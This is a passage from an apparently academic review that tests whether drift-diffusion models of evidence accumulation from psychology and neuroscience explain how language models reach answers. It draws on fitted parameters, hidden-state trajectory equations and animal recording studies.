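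| Player | Memory β | Sharpness κ | Bias toward A, final choice | Tendency to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.08 | 1.71 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | −2.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | −0.05 | 1.60 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | −0.06 | 1.74 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5, low effort | −0.04 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 1.45 |
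| GPT-5, high effort | −0.01 | 2.06 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Guiomar and colleagues conclude that reasoning moves the models toward human-like behaviour. This is clearest for sharpness, which was between 1.60 and 2.06 in all eight high-effort models. Their memory was more even than people's. Over 15 rounds, the least influential result counted at least 46% as much as the most influential one in these models, compared with 32% in people. All eight still preferred button A.

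The extreme memory value for gpt-oss-20b at low effort may be unreliable, because the model's low κ implies that its choices hardly depend on the evidence, and the data then can't determine β well. Taken at face value, it would mean that the second result counts only a tenth as much as the first. A sample of the model's reasoning is consistent with such heavy weighting of early results. In a 15-round game, its low-effort reasoning included only the observation that C had come up red twice, which was true of the first two presses, and it chose C. Its high-effort reasoning included a tally of every round, with three reds in four presses for A and five in seven for C, and it correctly chose A.

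That tally compared shares of red results instead of adding up log odds. Comparing shares gives the right answer here, but it would favour a button with one red in one press over a button with eight reds in nine, although the second is about 12 times as likely to be the biased one. A model that reasoned this way could look like a good accumulator in most games without adding up evidence in Wald's sense.

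This experiment tests how players weight evidence and whether they start with a bias. It can't test for a threshold, because the experimenters set the number of rounds. The randomness is in the final choice, whereas in the drift-diffusion model it is in the accumulation. Since all the earlier results remain in the prompt, "memory" here means which results the choice depends on, not which ones the model has retained.

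Guiomar and colleagues also compared the fitted model with the internal states of gpt-oss-20b. In one example game, the evidence switched from favouring C to favouring A around round 11. At high effort, the internal state moved from the region associated with C to that associated with A a few rounds later, but at low effort it stayed near C. However, they took these states from the last five tokens of the reasoning, when the text may already have named the button, so the match could reflect the written answer rather than an internal sum of the evidence.

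### Four signs of a decision variable

The final score gap can be tested more directly. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, asked whether it behaves like a decision variable. They used a simple model from neuroscience:

d = Δ + ε

Δ is the strength of the evidence, positive for one answer and negative for the other, and ε is random noise. The sign of d determines the choice, and its size determines how confident the decider should be. If the score gap tracks d, it should show four patterns.

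- *Choices follow the evidence.* The more strongly an image favours an answer, the more often the model should choose it.
- *The signed gap follows the evidence.* It should move steadily from negative to positive as the evidence shifts from one answer to the other.
- *The gap predicts accuracy at a fixed difficulty.* Among equally hard images, the model should be right more often when its gap is large.
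- *Confidence rises with the evidence on correct trials and falls with it on errors.* On a graph, the two lines spread apart from a common point, so researchers call this pattern the folded X.

The line for errors falls because, when the evidence strongly favours the right answer, only an unusually large burst of noise can push d to the wrong side, and even then d rarely lands far on that side. With noise of standard deviation 1, raising the evidence from 0.5 to 2 reduces the average size of d on errors from 0.64 to 0.37, while on correct trials it increases from 1.01 to 2.06.

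The last two signs require noise, which a forward pass lacks, so Kumaran and colleagues varied details of the images that were irrelevant to the question. In one task, the model compared the contrast of two patches of visual noise, and each new image had the same contrast difference but a different random pattern. Experimenters do much the same in the dots task when they fix the share of dots that move together but redraw the dots on every trial. Varying irrelevant details is a better substitute for noise than using different questions, because the strength of the evidence stays the same.

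A version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts images showed all four signs on three visual tasks: comparing contrast, comparing the sizes of two circles, and judging whether a shape was round or angular. In the contrast task, at a fixed difficulty, each one-unit increase in the size of the gap multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 60 (coefficient 4.12). As the evidence got stronger, the gap grew on correct trials (slope +8.08) and shrank on errors (slope −1.11). The circle task showed the same pattern, with slopes of +7.21 and −3.70.

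The same pattern appeared when the evidence came from the model's own knowledge. When asked which of two cities had more people, Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, but the slopes were still positive on correct trials (+0.304) and negative on errors (−0.145). Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results on the tasks where Kumaran and colleagues tested them, except that Gemma 3's gap stayed flat instead of falling on errors in the contrast task.

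A fixed bias could produce part of this pattern without any noise. When the two circles were the same size, Qwen chose "below" on only about 12.5% of trials. If this bias shifts the score gap toward "above" by a fixed amount, the model will be wrong whenever the lower circle is larger by too little to offset the shift. The wrong answer's lead will then shrink as the difference in size grows, as the folded X requires. At a fixed difficulty, errors will also have smaller gaps than correct answers. The contrast task is probably better evidence, because Qwen's bias there was much smaller relative to the range of images.

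The gap also predicted which answers Qwen later withheld. When Qwen was shown its own contrast answers and told to withhold any that it thought had less than a 60% chance of being right, it withheld 87.7% of them. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time, but the ones it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, so it was far more cautious than the instruction required. Its decisions agreed with a cutoff on the size of the gap in 91.6% of cases, compared with about 78% if the cutoff had withheld the same share of answers at random. This cutoff isn't the threshold of the drift-diffusion model, though, because the first answer already exists and no further evidence comes in.

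### When the images get more complicated

The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 computer-generated scenes of coloured objects and asked whether two groups had the same number of objects or whether a particular object was present. They made the questions harder by blurring the images. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the signs of accumulation that depend on which answer the evidence favours no longer apply.

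The size of the gap still helped predict which answers were right, even after accounting for the amount of blur. On correct trials, the gap grew as the images became clearer. On errors, it stayed about the same in three of the four combinations of model and task, and rose slightly when Qwen compared counts.

Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the theory, because nobody knows how blur changes the evidence these models use. That is reasonable, but it limits how widely the theory can be tested. The folded X is a strong test only when the experimenter can define and control the evidence, and most questions people ask language models are more like the blurred scenes.

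### What the signs cannot distinguish

Kumaran and colleagues describe their model as one of a broad class of noisy decision models that includes drift-diffusion, but their equation doesn't include time. A decision-maker that answered from a single noisy sample of the evidence would show all four signs, so the signs can't establish that anything accumulated. They also can't establish whether the gap represents a probability of being right or just the strength of the evidence. To find out, experimenters would have to vary the reliability of the evidence independently of its strength.

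The signs do help distinguish two versions of the drift-diffusion model. With a fixed deadline, x at time T is the sum of drift and noise, so it has the same form as d and shows the same signs. In free response with constant thresholds, the final size of x is the same for easy and hard images and for right and wrong answers, so it can't predict accuracy or produce a folded X. So if the final score gap is the decision variable, Qwen's direct answers fit a deadline or a single noisy look better than a process that stops at a threshold.

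## Do equations with drift and noise, fitted to hidden states, test the psychological model?

Some researchers have fitted equations with drift and noise to a language model's hidden states, which are its internal vectors at successive layers or sentences. They sometimes call the result a drift-diffusion system, but the term implies less here than it does in psychology.

### Two meanings of drift-diffusion

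In physics, drift and diffusion are the two parts of a very general equation, which *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) writes as

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dW

The drift f is the systematic part of the motion, and g sets the size of the random part. Here x can have any number of dimensions, and the drift can change with position and time. The psychological model is a special case with one dimension and a constant drift, plus two thresholds that determine which choice is made and when.

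An equation with drift and noise fits the path of a pollen grain in a stream well, because a crosscurrent carries the grain toward one bank while water molecules jostle it at random. The psychological model would also require us to assume that the grain "chooses" the bank it touches first and that the process ends when it touches a bank. A good fit to the grain's path is not evidence for either assumption.

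### Paths through the layers

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and ran thousands of them through a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers. They recorded the vector at the last token after every layer, so each chunk left a path of 24 points. The points from all the chunks at one layer form a cloud, which rotates and stretches from layer to layer. To predict a position τ layers after layer t, they used

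x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ)

Reading from the right, R(t)ᵀ expresses the position along the cloud's own axes at layer t. Λ stretches each coordinate by the ratio of the cloud's extent at the two layers, and R(t+τ) turns the result to match the cloud's axes at the later layer. The last term, w, is the error. In each coordinate it was close to normally distributed, with mean zero and variance

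0.64 × exp(0.18(t+τ))

so the variance grew by about 20% per layer.

Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models followed the same general pattern, although errors were unusually large at the last layer of Mistral and the Llama 3.2 models. GPT-2 with random weights did not follow it, so the pattern depends on training and not just on the architecture.

The predicted clouds closely resemble the real ones. A linear classifier trained to tell real positions from predicted ones was right only 46 to 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Simulated paths from layer 12 to layer 16, including noise, also closely matched the real clouds along their main axes.

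This match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Sarfati and colleagues took the stretch factors from the real clouds, which guarantees that the predicted cloud has the right extent along every axis. The cloud would have looked the same if the equation had put every chunk in some other chunk's place. But a theory of decisions has to get individual cases right, so it can't put a question whose answer is "left" where one whose answer is "right" belongs.

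The chunks also don't involve a choice between two answers, so the study has no decision variable or threshold and doesn't test whether harder questions have lower drift.

### Noise in a network that has none

Sarfati and colleagues note that the real paths are deterministic, so the same chunk always follows the same path. The noise term w stands for everything the layers do beyond a rotation and a stretch, including bringing in information from earlier tokens through attention. In the psychological model, by contrast, noise makes repeated trials of the same item differ.

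The errors don't behave like accumulating noise, either. Their variance depends only on the layer being predicted, so predicting layer 20 from layer 19 leaves as much error as predicting it from layer 12. If each layer added independent noise of constant size, predicting eight layers ahead would leave eight times the variance of predicting one ahead. (Sarfati and colleagues also give a continuous version of their equation, in which noise does accumulate. Over a single layer, that noise has only about a sixth of the variance in the formula above.)

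The errors must also depend on position, unlike the noise in the drift-diffusion model. Suppose the real positions have an average squared value of 10 along some axis. The stretch gives the predicted positions the same average. If the errors had an average squared value of 4 and were independent of the predictions, the average for the real positions would be 14. It is 10, so the errors must tend to point back toward zero where the prediction is large.

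In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) tested similar equations against alternatives on two small Pythia models. For each vocabulary token, he averaged the vectors at all positions where that token came next, which gave one average path through the layers. He then fitted the equations to 80% of the tokens and used them to predict the layer-to-layer steps of the rest. In a 16-dimensional summary, a drift with squared terms explained a median of 83% of the variance, compared with 69% for a linear drift. But most of that advantage came from the shape of the cloud of points in the summary. With all the dimensions included, the nonlinear part made up only about 3% of the average paths' steps, but typically 17% of individual vectors' steps.

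His simulations are more relevant to the noise. When he drew a fresh error at every layer, the simulated tokens ended up too close together, with 45 to 91% of the real spread before the final step. When each simulated token kept the full sequence of errors from one real token, the spread was 93 to 119% of the real one. So the errors persist from layer to layer, which fits the correlated layer updates that Gahtan and colleagues found. In the psychological model, a persistent difference between items would count as variation in drift rate, and only the part of the error that is new at each layer would count as noise.

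Some of this persistence may come from the averaging. If a token occurs only five times, its average is unreliable, and the same five occurrences go into the average at every layer. Quemy describes the noise term as what the drift leaves unexplained, and doesn't claim to have established a diffusion.

### From sentence to sentence

A noise term is easier to justify for written reasoning, because the model generates the text by random sampling. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer vector at the end of each sentence for eight models on seven benchmarks. This gave them about 9,800 texts and 40,000 steps between sentences. They reduced the vectors to the 40 directions that varied most, which accounted for about half the variance.

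A single linear rule predicted the next vector with an R² of about 0.51. Its errors fell into clusters, so they fitted an equation that switches between four regimes:

h_{t+1} = h_t + V(M_z Vᵀh_t + b_z) + ε_t

Here h_t is the vector after sentence t, V contains the 40 directions, and z is the current regime. Each regime has its own constant push b_z, noise level in ε_t, and matrix M_z, which makes the push depend on position. On texts not used in the fitting, R² rose to 0.68.

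Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes could be phases such as breaking down the problem, putting together the answer, exploring, and getting stuck in a loop. These labels are tentative. They found the regimes by clustering the errors of the linear rule, and chose four using a statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity.

The equation predicts the next hidden state, not the answer. Still, one comparison bears on the psychological model's assumption that drift doesn't depend on position. The full equation had an R² of 0.74. Keeping the four regimes but making the drift constant within each one lowered it to 0.35, the worst result of any variant.

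This rules out constant drift for the hidden state as a whole, but a preference between answers could still drift at a constant rate. Much of a sentence's final vector probably reflects what that sentence is about. Such features fluctuate around an average, so a high value tends to be followed by a lower one. An equation with constant drift can't capture this.

The data are also poorly suited to testing gradual accumulation. Each text has only about four steps, and Carson and Reisizadeh discarded the smallest steps as jitter, even though small steps make up much of the movement in a diffusion process.

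Their equation has no threshold. The chance of switching regimes depends only on the current regime, not on how far the vector has moved in any direction, so the equation could not represent a model that commits when its evidence reaches a fixed level.

### A score for one belief

One experiment in the same paper does include something close to a decision variable. Carson and Reisizadeh had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B reason about topics such as health myths and conspiracy theories, for about 50 sentences at a time. In some texts, they inserted prompts at set points that nudged the model toward a false claim. At every step they asked the model whether the claim was true, and computed

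belief score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

The log odds of this score equal the difference between the scores for "True" and "False", so this is a form of forced answering in which the evidence comes partly from outside.

The scores clustered near 0 and 1. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted three regimes, for scores below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, and above 0.8. The fitted equation correctly predicted whether the model would end up accepting the claim in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma, better than a single linear rule or a small recurrent network.

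The clustering doesn't require a jump or a threshold, because even a score gap that rises steadily over a wide range gives probabilities mostly close to 0 or 1. Each text also ran for about 50 sentences regardless of the score, so this is a fixed-deadline task.

In the high-score regime, the fitted equation pulled the hidden state toward even stronger acceptance of the claim. Carson and Reisizadeh compare such regimes to valleys in a landscape, where a particle usually stays in one valley but noise sometimes carries it over the ridge into another. This account is an alternative to the psychological model, in which nothing pulls x toward the answer already ahead. It could also explain how a preference stays stable without a stopping point.

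### The same movement from different places

An equation can accurately describe how a hidden-state vector moves without showing how the movement affects the decision. In a drift-diffusion process where positive x favors the right answer and the threshold is 1.5, a step of +0.5 from x = −1 leaves the wrong answer ahead, while the same step from x = 1.2 crosses the threshold and ends the decision.

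*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports a similar problem in real networks. The researchers ran each candidate answer to a question through Llama-3.1-8B and trained a detector to pick the correct one from the changes between layers. Adding limited information about where those changes took place raised the detector's accuracy on benchmarks not seen in training by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the training set. When it was trained on one set of science questions, its average accuracy rose from 63% to 75%. Making the detector four times as wide without this information did not close the gap. The researchers supplied the candidate answers, so these results concern recognising correct answers, not how the model chooses its own.

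Adding the position of one vector still doesn't give the full state of the computation. *Chaos in reason* (2026) argues that a token's hidden state mostly holds information local to that token, and that the effective state is spread over the whole context. Two texts could have the same vector at the end of a sentence and then diverge, because later tokens can attend to different earlier ones. In the psychological model, by contrast, the past affects what happens next only through the current x.

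The shape of a path can also mislead. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measures directness, the distance between a path's endpoints divided by the distance travelled. In a random walk without drift, the distance between endpoints grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the distance travelled grows in proportion to the number of steps. A text four times as long therefore looks half as direct, even if the process is otherwise the same.

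After correcting for length, Gjølbye and colleagues found that harder competitive programming problems produced more direct paths in all six reasoning models, with a median correlation of +0.41 between difficulty and directness. The correlation was +0.26 on logic problems and only +0.05 in mathematics. Before the correction, harder programming problems had seemed to produce less direct paths.

The drift-diffusion model predicts no correlation here, because the drift rate doesn't affect the shape of paths that reach the same threshold in the same time. But this prediction applies to the decision variable, whereas Gjølbye and colleagues measured the entire hidden state. A programming problem also isn't a choice between two answers.

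These equations summarise behaviour, and some of the papers describe them that way. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), which also treats text generation as motion through a landscape, states that its landscape is inferred from the paths and cannot be derived from the network's weights.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start by projecting the motion onto the score gap. Let u again be the difference between the final weights for the two answers, and leave out the final normalisation. In Carson and Reisizadeh's equation, the gap then changes with each sentence by

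u·V(M_z Vᵀh_t + b_z) + u·ε_t

The psychological model requires the first term to be constant throughout a text. If the term depends on the gap, the process is a leaky or self-reinforcing accumulator. If it depends on other parts of h_t, an equation for the gap alone is incomplete.

Two details complicate this. The 40 directions are the ones that vary most, and u may lie mostly outside them, where the equation allows no drift. Also, the final vector at the end of a sentence determines the first word of the next sentence, not the answer to the question, so researchers would need to add a forced-answer phrase after each sentence and use the vector that follows it, much as in the belief questions.

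The test also needs to be able to show that there is no threshold. In free-response reasoning, researchers could fit two versions of the equation, one in which the text ends when the gap reaches a fixed level and one in which the chance of ending doesn't depend on the gap. If there is a threshold, the first version should better predict both when new texts end and which answer they give. Running each question several times would separate the noise within a question from differences in drift between questions.

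The rival models should include a single jump, a leaky accumulator and the two-valley landscape, and researchers should compare them on questions not used in the fitting. They should also give every rival an equally flexible description of the noise. In Quemy's comparisons, an equation that did not depend on the vector's position, but allowed the noise to be correlated across dimensions, did better than a position-dependent drift with simpler noise on a few of the twelve layer steps. When both had the richer noise, the position-dependent drift did better on all twelve.

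## What would a good fit show about how a model decides?

A drift-diffusion fit might predict a language model's answers and the length of its reasoning better than any alternative and still be wrong about what happens inside the language model, because different processes can produce the same choices and times. Psychologists and neuroscientists have faced this problem for decades with people and animals, and some of their solutions also apply to language models.

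### Deciding without adding anything up

*Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2020) compares the drift-diffusion model with two rules that never add up evidence. Under extrema detection, the decider looks at noisy samples one at a time, forgets each one that doesn't pass a threshold, and answers as soon as one does. Under the snapshot rule, the decider takes a single sample at a random moment and answers from it. Under both rules, the decider guesses if the display ends before it gets the sample it needs.

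Extrema detection is easy to work out. Let each sample have mean μ and standard deviation 1, and let the thresholds be +θ and −θ. If p₊ is the chance that a sample lands above +θ and p₋ the chance that it lands below −θ, then

probability of a correct choice = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)

mean number of samples = 1 / (p₊ + p₋)

| Evidence μ | Threshold θ | Correct | Mean number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 77% | 19 |
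| 0.25 | 3 | 84% | 281 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 96% | 155 |

Weaker evidence makes this decider slower and less accurate, and a higher threshold makes it slower and more accurate. Right and wrong answers take equally long, as in the basic drift-diffusion model.

With μ = 0.25, though, extrema detection needs 281 samples to reach 84% accuracy, while an accumulator needs about 9. Extrema detection can therefore match a person's speed and accuracy only if the person sees the evidence much more clearly than an accumulator would require. When Stine and colleagues fitted both models to six people, extrema detection needed a signal-to-noise parameter 4 to 7 times as high. Choices and times alone don't reveal how clearly the decider sees the evidence, so a researcher who fits only one of the models would probably not notice if it were the wrong one.

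Other familiar signs of accumulation can also appear without it. People become more accurate when they watch for longer, as they would if they were averaging out noise, but accuracy would also improve under extrema detection or a snapshot rule because fewer trials would end in a guess. Early and late evidence can have equal weight on average under a perfect running sum, or under a rule that uses a single snapshot from a random moment in each trial. Decision times under extrema detection are most common at the very start and then tail off, unlike human response times, but adding a variable non-decision time hides this difference.

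Stine and colleagues simulated an extrema detector, which does not add up evidence over time. A drift-diffusion model fitted only to the detector's mean response times still predicted its accuracy closely, much as Kang and colleagues' fits predicted people's choices. A drift-diffusion model can therefore pass a demanding test, predicting one kind of data from another, even when the system it describes does not accumulate evidence.

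A reasoning model could follow a similar rule by writing until one line happens to settle the question. It would write more on harder questions, and its confidence would rise mostly in one jump, as Scalena and colleagues found in many texts. Davidson measured longer reasoning on closely matched options, which fits this rule as well as it fits accumulation.

### Designs that separate the rules

The simplest remedy is more data. Stine and colleagues simulated 600 data sets from the two rules to test whether they could identify the better-fitting model. With 120 trials per set, 181 of 200 sets gave no strong support to either model. With 12,000 trials per set, all but one gave strong support to the rule that had produced the data. Few people will complete 12,000 trials, but a language model can easily run that many.

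They also designed a task that limits how freely the wrong model's parameters can be adjusted to fit the data. In some blocks people answered when they were ready, and in others the experimenters set the viewing time. The dots were the same in both, so one signal-to-noise parameter had to fit both sets of results. To measure non-decision time separately, they showed dots that all moved together and asked people to respond as fast as possible. With these constraints, extrema detection failed at least one test for every person. Three of the six people accumulated evidence almost perfectly. Two others seemed to lose old evidence with a time constant of about 0.8 seconds, and none of the models explained the sixth person's results.

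To test the drift-diffusion model on a language model, researchers would estimate the drift rate from reasoning that ends on its own, then use it to predict accuracy when they cut the reasoning off at set lengths. They would use trivially easy questions to measure how much text the language model writes regardless of the evidence, which is the counterpart of non-decision time.

*Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* (Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues, 2023) used tasks where the experimenter sets the strength of each piece of evidence. This creates some "disagree trials", on which the largest single piece favours one answer and the total favours the other. An accumulator should mostly follow the total on these trials, while an extrema detector should mostly follow the largest piece. Two monkeys each followed the total on more than half of their disagree trials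 (1,865 and 1,831 trials).

To test the snapshot rule, they divided each sequence into early evidence E and late evidence L. If S is an S-shaped function that turns evidence into a probability, the two accounts predict

accumulation: P(right) = S(E + L)

one half only: P(right) = ½ S(E) + ½ S(L)

If the early evidence points very strongly to the right and the late evidence is neutral, an accumulator answers "right" almost every time. A snapshot rule that uses only one half of the evidence, chosen at random, answers "right" 75% of the time, because it guesses whenever it uses the neutral half. The animals' choices depended mostly on the sum of the early and late evidence, though less clearly in one monkey. Nine people and five rats gave similar results in other tasks, and eight of the nine people were more accurate than any snapshot rule could have been.

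Similar tests would work on language models. In Guiomar and colleagues' button game, three reds in favour of a button slightly outweigh one green against it, although the green is the largest single piece of evidence. Games with this pattern could show whether a model adds up the results or reacts to the green. These games have a fixed length, like the tasks Hyafil and colleagues analysed, so they wouldn't test for a threshold.

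### A brain signal that fits both accounts

Recording brain activity doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. In *Probing the role of sequential sampling and integration in decisions*, Hajimohammadi, Mohr and colleagues (2026) had 16 people spend 1.6 seconds comparing contrasts in an image without visual noise. On some trials the contrast difference disappeared early, without the participants' knowledge. The researchers also recorded the centro-parietal positivity, a brain wave that rises gradually during decisions and that many neuroscientists treat as a sign of accumulating evidence.

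The researchers then fitted two models to accuracy and the brain wave together. One model accumulated evidence. In the other, the first extreme sample triggered a single pulse of fixed shape. Because the pulse comes at a different time on each trial, its average over trials rises gradually. The two models fitted about equally well, and eLife's assessment of the study describes the behaviour and neural signals as "equally consistent with both alternatives".

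The published reviews give reasons to doubt both accounts. To fit the data, the accumulation model needed a drift rate 8.7 times as high for strong contrast as for weak, while brain signals of motor preparation suggested a ratio of about 3.5. Other features of those signals supported accumulation. One reviewer objected that the paper by Hajimohammadi and colleagues proposes no circuit that could produce the pulse. Another objected that a pulse that takes up to 0.45 seconds to peak is itself close to a gradual build-up.

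### Can a flexible version fit anything?

Extrema detection looks like drift-diffusion but is a different process. The drift-diffusion model may also be flexible enough to fit any process.

If we remove the noise within each trial and let the drift rate vary freely between trials, x moves in a straight line and reaches a threshold at time a/|v|. With a = 1.5, a drift of 0.5 takes 3 time units and a drift of 0.1 takes 15. We can then reproduce any set of choices and times by assigning each trial the drift that gives its time, positive for one answer and negative for the other. Because this works for any data, the perfect fit isn't evidence about how the language model decides.

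In 2014, Matt Jones and Ehtibar Dzhafarov proved that the drift-diffusion model can match any pattern of choices and response times if its variation between trials can take any form. They concluded that its testable content comes from assumptions that researchers usually treat as technical details, such as a normal distribution of drift rates.

Philip Smith, Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon replied that the proof relies on "diffusion" models with little or no diffusion. In the standard model, noise within a trial causes most of the variation in response times, and variation between trials mainly determines whether errors are fast or slow. Andrew Heathcote, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Scott Brown added that nobody uses a model with arbitrary distributions, so its failings don't apply to the models people do use. Jones and Dzhafarov answered that the usual restrictions are ad hoc.

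The replies seem right that data can contradict the standard model with its usual restrictions, as the nearly symmetric response times of the two monkeys on the dots task did. But Jones and Dzhafarov's objection matters more for language models, because no tradition or theory specifies how drift should vary from prompt to prompt.

This objection is most serious for layer-by-layer fits, because Smith and colleagues' defence depends on noise within a trial, which a forward pass lacks. With an unrestricted distribution of drift rates, such a fit is the noise-free version described above, and it can't fail. Written reasoning does have noise within a trial, but researchers should still specify the form of the drift distribution before fitting any data.

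Changing the threshold gives a sharper test. Without noise, doubling the threshold doubles every decision time but changes no choices, because the sign of the drift alone determines the answer. A higher threshold also makes choices more accurate when there is noise. The flexible version can reproduce this gain in accuracy only if the drift rates change along with the threshold. Jones and Dzhafarov noted that assuming fixed drift rates under speed and accuracy instructions restricts the model, though they considered the assumption questionable.

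### Steps or ramps in single decisions

If choices and response times can't show how a decision forms, researchers can look for the decision variable directly. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey brain involved in eye movements, neurons' average firing rate rises gradually during a decision. But the same average could come from trials in which the rate jumps once, at a different time in each trial.

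In 2015, Kenneth Latimer and colleagues tested the two accounts against the spikes of individual LIP neurons. For most neurons, a model with one sudden jump in firing rate described single trials better than diffusion to a bound. Michael Shadlen and colleagues objected that the analysis relied on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that the jump model explained other findings less well. Latimer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only a better statistical description of the spikes. The dispute lasted partly because one neuron's spikes are too irregular to show the path of a single decision.

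Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time while two monkeys judged moving dots. They used a set of weights to combine the neurons' activity into one number at each moment. Three different sets of weights gave similar results. On single trials this number wandered up and down instead of climbing smoothly. Its variance across trials grew roughly in proportion to time, then more slowly, as expected for a process with an upper bound.

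The correlation between early and late values also followed the pattern of a diffusion process. In a pure diffusion, the correlation between the values at times t₁ and t₂ is √(t₁/t₂), so the values at 100 and 400 milliseconds after the start have a correlation of 0.5. Steinemann and colleagues adjusted the predicted correlations for the smoothing of the neural data.

Variance and correlation alone can't rule out steps. For example, a signal could start at 0 and jump once to +1 or −1 with equal chance, at a time spread evenly over the trial. Its variance would also grow in proportion to time, and its correlations would also be √(t₁/t₂). (In the earlier example of ten jumping runs, the variance fell again only because every run jumped to the same answer.) But the jumping signal would take only three values, while a diffusing signal's values spread out smoothly. The wandering of the recorded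 paths is therefore important further evidence for diffusion. In a language model, the equivalent check would look at the score gaps in single runs.

### A switch at commitment

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, looked at what happens to neural activity when an animal makes up its mind. Twelve rats heard clicks from the left and the right and had to turn to the side with more clicks. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in the frontal cortex and striatum, and described their joint activity as

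dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise

where z is a short list of numbers that summarises the activity and u is the sound. F(z, 0) gives the change that would happen in silence, which Luo and colleagues call the autonomous dynamics. The remainder, F(z, u) − F(z, 0), is the change due to the clicks.

At first the clicks drove most of the movement in z. Later the autonomous dynamics did, and the activity changed direction. Luo and colleagues proposed that this switch marks commitment. To time it on single trials, they extended a drift-diffusion model by giving each neuron one weight for its response to x before the threshold and another for afterwards.

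The researchers could identify a commitment time in 34.7% of trials, and it varied widely relative to both the start of the sound and the rat's movement. Clicks before that time influenced the choice, but the influence of later clicks fell abruptly to zero, as an absorbing threshold predicts. When the researchers aligned the trials to the start of the sound instead of the commitment time, the drop became a smooth decline. The evidence isn't fully independent, because they fitted the model to the choices as well as to the neurons.

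The model can also explain why some neurons ramp and others step. A neuron whose two weights are equal ramps until commitment, while one that responds mainly after commitment appears to step. Both kinds of neuron can take part in the same gradual decision, so a step in one neuron, or in one direction of a language model's residual stream, doesn't show that the decision itself was sudden.

Rats in this task behave much as the drift-diffusion model predicts. But three existing proposals for how neurons might implement such a process, including one where activity moves along a line between two stable end points, fitted the recordings less well than the unrestricted version of F. A drift-diffusion model can therefore describe behaviour well and still suggest the wrong picture of the network.

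### Cortex and five language models

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) looks for a similar switch in language models. It describes brain activity and the models' hidden states with the same linear rule,

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + noise

where x is a short list of numbers that summarises the current state, u is the input from outside, and the matrices A and B determine how much each contributes. The input-driven share is the fraction of the variance in the next state that u alone explains. The self-generated share is the additional fraction that the current state explains.

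In recordings from the rat orbitofrontal cortex, the input-driven share was 0.10 and the self-generated share was 0.73. In five language models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B), measured from token to token, the input-driven share ranged from 0.48 to 0.56 and the self-generated share from 0.26 to 0.33.

The contrast between the rats and the models depends on how many numbers describe the input. The original analysis used two for the rats and eight for the models. When the two smaller Qwen models were also given only two, their input-driven share fell to about 0.2, and they too became mostly self-generated. With eight numbers for both, the original difference returned. That comparison isn't fully fair either, because the models' eight numbers came from their actual input, while the rats' eight were different ways of expressing the value and timing of a reward.

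The study measures persistence by the size of A's largest eigenvalue. A value near 1 means a disturbance to the state fades slowly. In the recordings from Luo and colleagues, the value rose from about 0.90 before commitment to about 0.93 shortly afterwards, and it increased in 75 of 115 sessions. Taken at face value, these figures mean a disturbance takes about 6.6 steps to halve before commitment and about 9.6 after, although the method is more reliable for changes than for exact levels.

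The language models completed short factual statements, and none showed a significant rise when it wrote its answer in any of 54 tests across models and layers in two rounds. But the confidence intervals were between 0.5 and 2.9 wide, at least 30 times the typical rise in the rats, so *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* reports that the tests could not detect or exclude a rise of that size. The tests also used the model's own output as the outside input, and the measure had been unreliable in that situation on artificial data. The tests did not include models that reason at length.

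The measure is misleading when applied across layers. On an artificial chain of stages with no feedback, it came out at about 0.5, although the true value is zero. A forward pass is also a chain of this kind, so *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* warns against relying on the measure there. A researcher who overlooked this could easily mistake the method's error for a lasting decision state.

### The same answers from a different network

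In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues made what they called the unfolding argument, that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has feedback. If a recurrent network runs for 20 steps, feeding its activity back into itself each time, we can build a feedforward network that gives the same output for every input by making each of its 20 layers a copy of one step.

In the letter-counting task, for example, a recurrent network can keep a running count and update it after each of 20 letters. An unfolded network can do the same sum in 20 layers. A third network can receive all 20 letters at once and add them in a single layer, without a running count. All three give the same answers, but only the first two have a decision variable that changes step by step.

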